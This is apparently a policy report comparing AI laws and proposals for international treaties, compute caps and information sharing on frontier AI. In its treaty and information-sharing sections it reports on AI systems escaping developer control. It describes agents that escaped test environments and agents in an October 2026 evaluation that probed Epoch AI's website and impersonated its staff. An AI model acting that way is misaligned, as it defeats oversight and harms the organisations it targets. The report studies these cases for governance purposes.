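The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to private actors through the AI Act. States need not apply the convention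 to activities that protect their national security. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. China has not signed. Signing expresses support, but a signatory is bound only after it has ratified the convention and the convention is in force. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

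The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more had arrived the day after the October record, it could not do so before February 2027. After more than two years, the convention has created no binding duties, whereas the EU began to apply its rules for general-purpose models within a year of the AI Act's entry into force.

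### California, New York, South Korea and China

Other legislatures have chosen different triggers and much lower penalties. California's SB 53 (2025) was the first US state law aimed at frontier developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Schwab and colleagues call the Framework Act, covers AI in general but adds special duties for the largest models. China has no single AI statute, and its 2023 measures on generative AI services are the closest equivalent.

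| Law | What triggers the main duties | What must be reported | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The model itself; serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In effect since January 2026 |
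| New York RAISE Act | Compute and revenue tests similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of technical advancement and severity | Results of risk management; no general duty to report serious incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In effect since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
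| China's generative AI measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Security assessments and algorithm filings for services that could influence public opinion; illegal content | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | In effect since August 2023 |

SB 53 relies heavily on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with its stated plans, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow them. But the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue 600 times as much as SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

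South Korea's fine is so small that a large developer could treat it as a fee. The country's law also covers very few models, because a model must meet all three conditions. According to Schwab and colleagues, the government was consulting in mid-2026 on a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI, and the notice might close part of the gap in incident reporting.

The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public and have no compute threshold. A small chatbot can therefore need official approval, while a much larger model that its developer uses only internally is not covered. The measures mainly restrict the content a service may produce, so they are a poor substitute for rules on dangerous capabilities. The state can, however, enforce them strongly by keeping a service off the market.

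The laws of California and China are important to this argument because they already bind companies at the frontier in both major powers, even though neither national government has accepted an international treaty on AI. Several of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and Chinese developers are under Beijing's direct authority.

The American state laws are less secure than the others because federal law can override (pre-empt) them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress or a successful legal challenge could displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Schwab and colleagues still classed SB 53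 as hard law in August 2026.

### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

Unlike California, most governments have no frontier developers within their borders to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", which have some influence as markets or rule-makers but no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, South Korea, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

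Five researchers collected laws, guidance, national strategies and bills in June and July 2026. They read the original texts and extracted every provision relevant to general-purpose AI on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a result. A language model did much of the first extraction, the researchers checked each record against its source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

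The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

Far fewer jurisdictions place binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require these developers to assess risks, and only the EU requires them to report serious incidents. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but a later section says that South Korea does. Either way, at least eighteen of the twenty have no binding evaluation duty of their own.

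A jurisdiction can be active on AI without binding the providers of general-purpose models. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, twelve of them binding, but those twelve come from laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute runs advanced tests on models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order changes. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results.

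Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted laws with mandatory duties for developers, but none had passed when the study closed. Chile's bill was closely modelled on the AI Act, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in that form. Companies, academics and civil society groups had all opposed it. This gives some reason to doubt that common rules will spread from one law to the next.

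The study probably understates how much compulsion companies face, because it records only the legal form of each rule. According to one interviewee, Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores central bank guidance risks its licence. The sample is not representative and leaves out defence. Basing the categories partly on the AI Act also favours the EU in any comparison. These limitations would not explain the near-absence of binding duties on developers.

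Eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. The convention covers AI systems of every kind, and its risk framework does not single out advanced general-purpose models. The convention also does not mention loss of control or help with building weapons of mass destruction, the two dangers that the researchers treated as specific to those models. Ratification changed little for the EU, which is relying on a law it already had. A government could still use the convention's general duties as a reason to regulate frontier models, but it would have to write those rules itself.

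### Whether differing laws fragment the market

The most common objection to this approach is that each new law adds its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and so splits the world market. This is partly true. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in South Korea, California and New York. A 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, found that the EU and California also define reportable harms differently, so a developer may have to examine the same event twice and reach different answers.

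How much this costs depends on what the developer has to change. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. Training the model is the expensive part, and the company does that once. But they also cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so maintaining a different version for each market would be costly.

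Each view has a drawback for those who rely on it. If Christoph is right, fragmentation does little harm, but European law will do little for people outside Europe. Iradukunda's view, if correct, means that one strict jurisdiction can raise standards for everyone, but also that companies will have good reason to complain about following foreign rules at home.

Developers can handle differences in thresholds and deadlines by preparing for the lowest compute threshold and the shortest reporting deadline, which also satisfies the others. This does not work where one country requires something that another forbids, so such conflicts are a stronger reason for governments to coordinate. Frontier rules also burden few companies. California's revenue test spares small developers its heaviest duties, and compute thresholds exclude almost everyone else.

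For now, missing laws are a bigger problem than conflicting ones. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only EU law requires developers to report serious incidents. That could change if pending bills pass, and companies that have already built a separate compliance system for each country would then find them expensive to merge. Compute thresholds would be fairly easy to align, since governments need only agree on a number. But fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, or some part of it, rely on written descriptions of what a model is or produces, and these would be much harder to reconcile.

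## The case for a binding global treaty or agency

The EU's AI Act binds foreign developers who want to sell in Europe. A developer who trains a dangerous model and keeps it off the European market is largely beyond the Commission's reach. For many harms that hardly matters, since a biased hiring tool does no damage in a country where nobody uses it. But supporters of a global treaty are concerned about systems that escape their developers' control or help somebody make a pandemic virus. Such a system could kill people in countries that had banned it.

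If one system could do this, rules that leave out any state able to build it will fail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but left others free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely.

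The argument also depends on timing. Nobody can predict what scale of training will produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments have to control every copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no developer can yet prove to a rival country that it has deleted all its copies. If governments wait for proof that a model is dangerous, it may therefore be impossible to contain by the time they act. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, similarly urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" while they can still intervene.

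How much this justifies depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most apparently put the chance lower. A much smaller risk could still justify a treaty, but perhaps not one that halts research for decades.

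In 2024, the UN's advisory body stopped short of recommending an agency. Others have proposed more demanding plans, which differ considerably in what they would forbid and who would enforce them.

### A UN convention on artificial general intelligence

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) consists of the Assembly's former presidents. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2 blog, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, though the Council has no role in making law. In 2024 the Council called for an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the nine-member panel, which included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of China. The panel submitted its report to the sitting president of the General Assembly, according to *High-Level AGI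 Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (The Millennium Project, 2025).

*Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish edition of UNCPGA's report, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. All the panel's members thought AGI was possible within the decade. They asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on it and consider four proposals.

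A global observatory would track AGI research and give governments early warnings, using the work of the UN's scientific panel. An international system would identify good practice and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would set the binding rules. It would sort AGI into risk tiers, with standards and licences for some and joint international research facilities for the riskiest. It would also set red lines, or tripwires, for AGI development. The last proposal was a quick study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps modelled on the IAEA.

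The report contains no prohibitions or numerical thresholds and names no enforcer, because it proposes a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explains that such a convention leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos was a member of the AGI panel. A framework convention is easier for states to join, but a government could sign it and then refuse the protocols that contained the expensive duties.

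A more basic problem with the certification proposal is that certifiers probably do not know how to recognise a safe AGI system. They would need to verify that it shared human values and did not deceive people. Developers themselves may not know how to build such a system, since the panel also wrote that leading developers had no viable way of preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. Certifiers who applied the standard honestly might have to refuse every applicant for years, which would amount to a moratorium.

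A year later the special session was still only a proposal. Glenn (2026) quotes Bengio in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council, as regretting that the UN's scientific panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said that its members worried more about present harms and inequality, and that both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the panel's report to leave out loss of control. The report did warn in July that developers lacked reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI, so the resistance was not complete. Still, AGI is not the main focus of the panel, which the observatory was supposed to draw on.

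### Certifying countries and using trade to enforce standards

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, start from trade law. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each to regulate its own companies. They model it on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering controls.

A country would earn a certificate by adopting the organisation's minimum standards in its own law and showing that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one version with three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for any frontier model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the training method, data and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess the model's risks. Companies that train models with more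 than a certain amount of compute would need a separate licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and would have to account for every specialised chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

Certified countries would enforce the standards at their borders by refusing goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. For example, a carmaker could not sell a car in a certified market if a developer in an uncertified country had trained the car's driving software. Certified countries could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified ones.

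Sanctions often fail because each government would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that refused would risk its own access to the market. The arrangement depends on a few large markets, however, and if one left, others might follow.

A small group of countries could start the scheme without a treaty and admit others later. A country with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The most advanced AI states might have reserved seats on the board, as nuclear states do at the IAEA, alongside states without frontier developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues among scientists, contains much the same idea, with access to global markets depending on an international audit of a country's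 rules.

Using national regulators protects commercial secrets, because foreign inspectors need not enter the leading laboratories, but the organisation must then judge each regulator largely from outside. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods, and they limit the scheme to civilian AI because military arms control will take longer. A government could therefore continue the riskiest work in a military laboratory and keep its certificate, which is a serious gap if one unsafe system could harm everyone. The threat of losing market access would also put far more pressure on a small exporter than on the United States or China, whose models many other countries want to buy.

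### A cap on frontier training

The third approach forbids training above a fixed amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed two limits, a "Moratorium Threshold" and a "Danger Threshold", and left the creation of an enforcement organisation to later negotiations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed such proposals and recommended a conditional treaty. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is more complete and suggests text for each of its fifteen articles.

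The draft treaty's first article bans the development of superintelligence. Because nobody can tell in advance whether a project will produce superintelligence, the draft treats unauthorised training above certain limits as an attempt to build it.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, on-site approval and approved techniques only |
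| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of older models | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not legally train its equivalent. People could still use R1 and other existing models, because the draft restricts new training.

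The limit on clusters is meant to make secret training slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second. They would need roughly four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would leave many chances to catch their owner. However, they would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about fifteen days. The draft requires the owner to report such a run, but monitoring large facilities would not reveal it.

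An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect facilities and update definitions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run between the two limits in person. Either side could refuse, so a Chinese official could block a run in California. Both governments would have to fear AI much more than they fear each other to accept a proposal this intrusive.

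MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes escalating responses to violations, from extra monitoring and sanctions to targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. States could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and the Executive Council would review whether it had been necessary and proportionate. These measures also apply to states that never joined. MIRI hopes that credible inspections would make such attacks unnecessary, but the draft could give a powerful state a legal pretext for one.

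The Council's voting rule weakens enforcement against its own members. If the Council has two members and decides by consensus, either could apparently block a finding against itself. MIRI relies instead on each country using its own intelligence services to monitor the other. That may detect a violation, but the two rivals would then decide how to respond.

MIRI does not expect states to sign all of this at once. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking chips at home. They would then exchange information, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods. They would negotiate binding limits and bring in other countries only after that. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to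 build superintelligence.

### When a limit should end

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had, among other things, spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. That might take decades. States may hesitate to accept a limit if they cannot tell what would end it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper from a July workshop in Seoul, considers a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. It rates seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap. The four criteria are how accurately a condition tracks whether AI development has become safe, whether the parties could verify that the condition had been met, how much freedom each state would keep, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

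| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
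| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A date is easy to verify but gives no information about safety. Progress in preparedness, such as better safety research and stronger defences against misuse, is the right thing to look for but is much harder to define. Finke notes that an absence of incidents is weak evidence because it shows how capped models behave, not how uncapped ones would.

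Finke therefore recommends combining a five-year cap with conditions for relaxing it, which a new organisation would propose during those five years. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

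Much of this structure resembles the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which Finke calls "perhaps the closest international agreement" to an AI cap. In START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their means of launching nuclear weapons and to accept detailed verification. The treaty was to last fifteen years, with a possible extension of five. Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The organisation that sets the conditions is modelled instead on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed themselves to research before they agreed on limits. Because AI moves faster, Finke puts the limits first and uses the research to decide when to lift them.

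START's history also shows a danger in fixed terms. Its later successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by five years only two days before it was due to expire. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed. A cap on AI could likewise end because relations had worsened, even though the original danger remained. Under Finke's plan, a single large state could end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension.

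Finke and MIRI also disagree about how much notice a state should give before leaving. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's twelve months would give the remaining members time to dismantle what the departing state could use. A shorter period makes joining safer but also makes it easier to cheat by leaving. The right choice depends on whether the greater threat comes from outside the agreement or from within it. If monitoring covered every capable country, Finke's reason for the shorter period would mostly disappear.

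### Objections and replies

A cap would delay good uses of AI as well as bad ones. The Council of Presidents' panel counted the loss of future benefits, such as new cures, among its six main risks. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Barnett replies that people could go on using existing models, so they would lose only improvements they did not yet have. This is a fair answer for the first few years, but less so if the halt lasted decades, because patients could die of diseases that better models might have helped to cure. Barnett's answer also depends on good monitoring. If states could not trust their methods for telling training from ordinary use, Barnett writes, they might have to switch chips off altogether.

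A harder objection is that a treaty would concentrate power. The MIRI draft would centralise AI hardware, track researchers and give two governments control over a technology that everyone uses. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these arrangements, but reply that superintelligence built by a private company might leave control with perhaps one to ten people, which would be worse. They compare the treaty with a very bad alternative and say little about milder ones, such as Trager and colleagues' scheme, in which national regulators keep most of the authority. Barnett does not reply directly to the objection, and recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and more to large cloud companies. That would make the hardware easier to track, but would also strengthen the companies whose influence over governments Barnett fears.

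Critics also doubt that diplomats can draft a treaty in time. The UN advisory body's interim report allowed two to three years for negotiating norms, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a compute limit set on the first day of talks would be 9 to 27 times too lenient by the end. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting a technical body set the numbers. Under the MIRI draft, that body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

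In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes steps that governments could take now to keep a later treaty possible, though the paper does not explain how to negotiate one faster. Governments could require new chips to report their location, stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Most of these steps need only domestic law, and none halts AI development. They would be worth taking even for a government that doubted it would ever want a cap, provided the cost stayed low.

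The same fall in compute requirements continues after a treaty enters into force. If a given ability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22, the MIRI draft's reporting limit, in about 4.2 years if r were 3 and in less than 14 months if r were 60. After that, a developer could train a model with that ability without telling anyone. Regulators could lower the limits each year, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Barnett accepts that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

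MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as hardware. The draft treaty would ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions are the weakest part of the plan, because an algorithm that fits in a notebook is much harder to detect than a data centre whose power supply is visible to satellites.

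Barnett argues that the erosion of a cap is a reason to act early, since governments cannot undo an algorithmic discovery and will get no warning when they have waited too long. The argument is sound but incomplete, because delay may already have limited what a cap can achieve. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially speed up the development of a dangerous successor, and says that containing such a model would require controls on its use as well as on training. According to the UN's scientific panel, AI agents already do better than human researchers on some short AI research tasks. If today's models are close to meeting Barnett's definition, a treaty that restricted training but not the use of existing models would come too late to achieve its purpose.

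## The case for sharing information about AI development

A few companies hold most of the evidence on whether today's models can already speed up the development of dangerous successors. Supporters of information sharing want governments to obtain that evidence now, while the debate over limits on AI continues.

### Training data and monitoring data

Calls to "share AI data" can mean sharing the data used to train models or sharing information about the models that developers are building. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a global AI data framework that covers training data and would help people build useful models. For example, clinics in several countries could use the framework's template contracts to pool chest X-rays and train a model that detects tuberculosis. Those contracts would not help a government find out whether a company abroad had trained a model that could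 write malware.

Governments need monitoring data on AI development. The advisory body's report addressed this need through the voluntary sharing of information about incidents and through a scientific panel that the body hoped would reduce the "information asymmetries" between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else.

The two kinds of sharing also face different objections. Pooling training data mostly raises concerns about privacy and copyright, while companies resist releasing monitoring data because of trade secrets and security. A government that joins a framework for sharing training data makes no commitment on monitoring.

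### Why facts might come before limits

One argument for sharing monitoring data is that governments cannot judge the risks of AI development without information about it. A finance ministry that thinks AI progress has stalled will want different laws from a security agency that thinks it is accelerating, and press releases don't contain enough information to show which is right.

Governments also need common facts to trust one another. A state that slows its own AI development may fall behind its rivals, so Barnett argues that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires states to verify what the others are doing. A government could use much the same monitoring whether it wanted to halt AI development, slow it down or make developers use particular safety techniques. Governments could therefore start building the monitoring before they choose between these aims. Barnett adds that close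 monitoring of training matters less to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety plans.

Finally, states give up less by sharing facts than by accepting limits. A company that reports a training run can still finish it, and a government that discloses an incident hands over no technology. An agreement to share information is therefore easier to reach, but it may change very little.

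The argument for sharing information is weakest where it assumes that sharing facts builds trust. Facts that rank competitors can also do harm, since a government that learns its rival is six months ahead may decide to speed up. Incident reports seem less likely to have this effect, because a flaw that let an AI agent escape from one company's test environment may exist at other companies too, and everyone gains by fixing it.

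### Who holds the facts

Monitoring data come in several kinds, and different people hold each of them.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Who receives it now | Is disclosure compulsory? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies, data centre owners | Business partners, export control officials, researchers working from public clues | No general duty in the EU, California, New York or South Korea | The most that a company or country could train |
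| Training compute | Developers, and partly their cloud suppliers | European Commission, for the largest models | Yes in the EU, above its threshold | The scale of a training run, and roughly the model's ability |
| Capability tests | Developers, outside evaluators, government institutes | The public, in the form developers choose; some regulators and institutes | Partly in the EU and California; US federal tests are voluntary | What a model can do, including dangerous things |
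| Internal use of models | Developers | California, in summary; the public, occasionally | California requires risk summaries from large developers | How far private models are ahead of public ones, and how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Serious incidents | Developers, users, victims | Regulators, the press, public databases | Yes in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 | How systems and safeguards fail in practice |

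Chips are currently the easiest to count. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make the advanced ones. But smuggled chips do not appear in the usual financial and supply chain records, and governments may not want to declare chips at military sites. Some governments might stockpile chips before a ban. Even an honest government would have trouble proving to a rival that it had no large undeclared cluster. The OECD lists live data on AI computing capacity among its new work. This should help show how much capacity exists overall, but not what anyone is using the chips for.

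Monitoring data can help legislators set compute thresholds for AI laws. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If McCandlish's figures include every stage of training, most of those models fall below the thresholds in California and South Korea. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of them, and a developer with one larger model would still have duties in California. Legislators chose these thresholds without knowing such figures.

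Companies and governments collect a good deal of information from capability tests, but much of this collection is voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Developers can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Some leading companies have also promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

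Outsiders know least about how companies use their own models. The charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A government institute that tested only public models that month would have examined a weaker system than the one Anthropic already had. If Anthropic had not chosen to publish the charts, outsiders might not have known this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this is narrower than a duty to report what the models can do or how much research the models do.

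Developers are not always the best source of information about incidents. In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation. The agents reached no private data. The public account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, came from Epoch AI itself and named the company involved, Trajectory Labs. An event with so little damage might not count as a serious incident under any current law, but near misses like this one are valuable to people who design safeguards. A reporting system open only to developers would miss accounts from the people and organizations affected.

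### Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process

The broadest scheme for company reporting is voluntary. The OECD built it at the G7's request to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, and launched it on 7 February 2025. The first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total for 2025 was 25.

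A second version followed on 28 May 2026. It has a simpler form, distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build or use applications, and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OECD (2026) lists the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report by the launch. By 19 November, the OECD's public list had 35 reports for the year.

These numbers are a poor measure of how well the reports cover frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Google in the 2025 analysis. The French developer Mistral had pledged to report but had no report on the list by 19 November. None of the 60 reports from the two years came from an organisation in China. Organisations in France filed ten of the 2026 reports, and those in the United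 States filed seven. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also filed reports. The OECD wanted wider participation, especially from small firms, and got it, but a school's report does not help track frontier AI.

The form has seven themes, among them risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-made content. The OECD has so far published two sets of results from the second version, both based on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. *Inside AI risk management* introduces them, and *Governing agentic AI* examines agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system in which an agent works, including its tools, its memory and the other systems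 it can reach.

That last figure is the most informative, because the same model is much more dangerous with access to a company's payment system than in an isolated chat window, and an assessment of the model alone can miss most of the risk. Some organisations may have done this work but left it out of their answers. Others may have reported work they did not do, since the OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them.

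A larger problem is that the scheme mostly collects descriptions of practices. These can show a regulator what other companies do about agents and give a small firm something to copy, but they are a poor way to find out how fast capabilities are rising. The next OECD analysis will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027, and it would not measure progress even with complete participation.

### Incident records and joint tests

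The OECD also runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which counts events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that companies keep to themselves. Coverage also depends on what journalists find interesting and which languages they write in. A rising count may reflect more incidents or only more reporting. The database is still useful for spotting new types of failure. For example, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that agents escaping their test environments have intensified the debate about AI risk.

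Government institutes produce their own evidence by testing models. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not from China.

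The network's work so far has mostly been about how to test AI. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tried out tests of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, mainly to compare their methods. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also discussed problems they had met when evaluating agents.

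Shared test results can mislead unless institutes use common methods. If one institute lets an agent try a hacking task once and another allows ten attempts, the second will report a more capable model even if both tested the same one. Two governments comparing those results might each conclude that the other was hiding something.

However, membership does not give an institute the right to test any system, so the network can improve its members' tests but cannot ensure that members test the most capable systems.

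### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all AI developers share a new kind of monitoring data, their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures. He argued that developers could then agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the whole field would agree to common limits.

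A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average surprise at the tokens that do come next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared at position i. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower loss and perplexity are better. Researchers measure the loss after pre-training, on text the model has not seen, and often call it pre-training loss.

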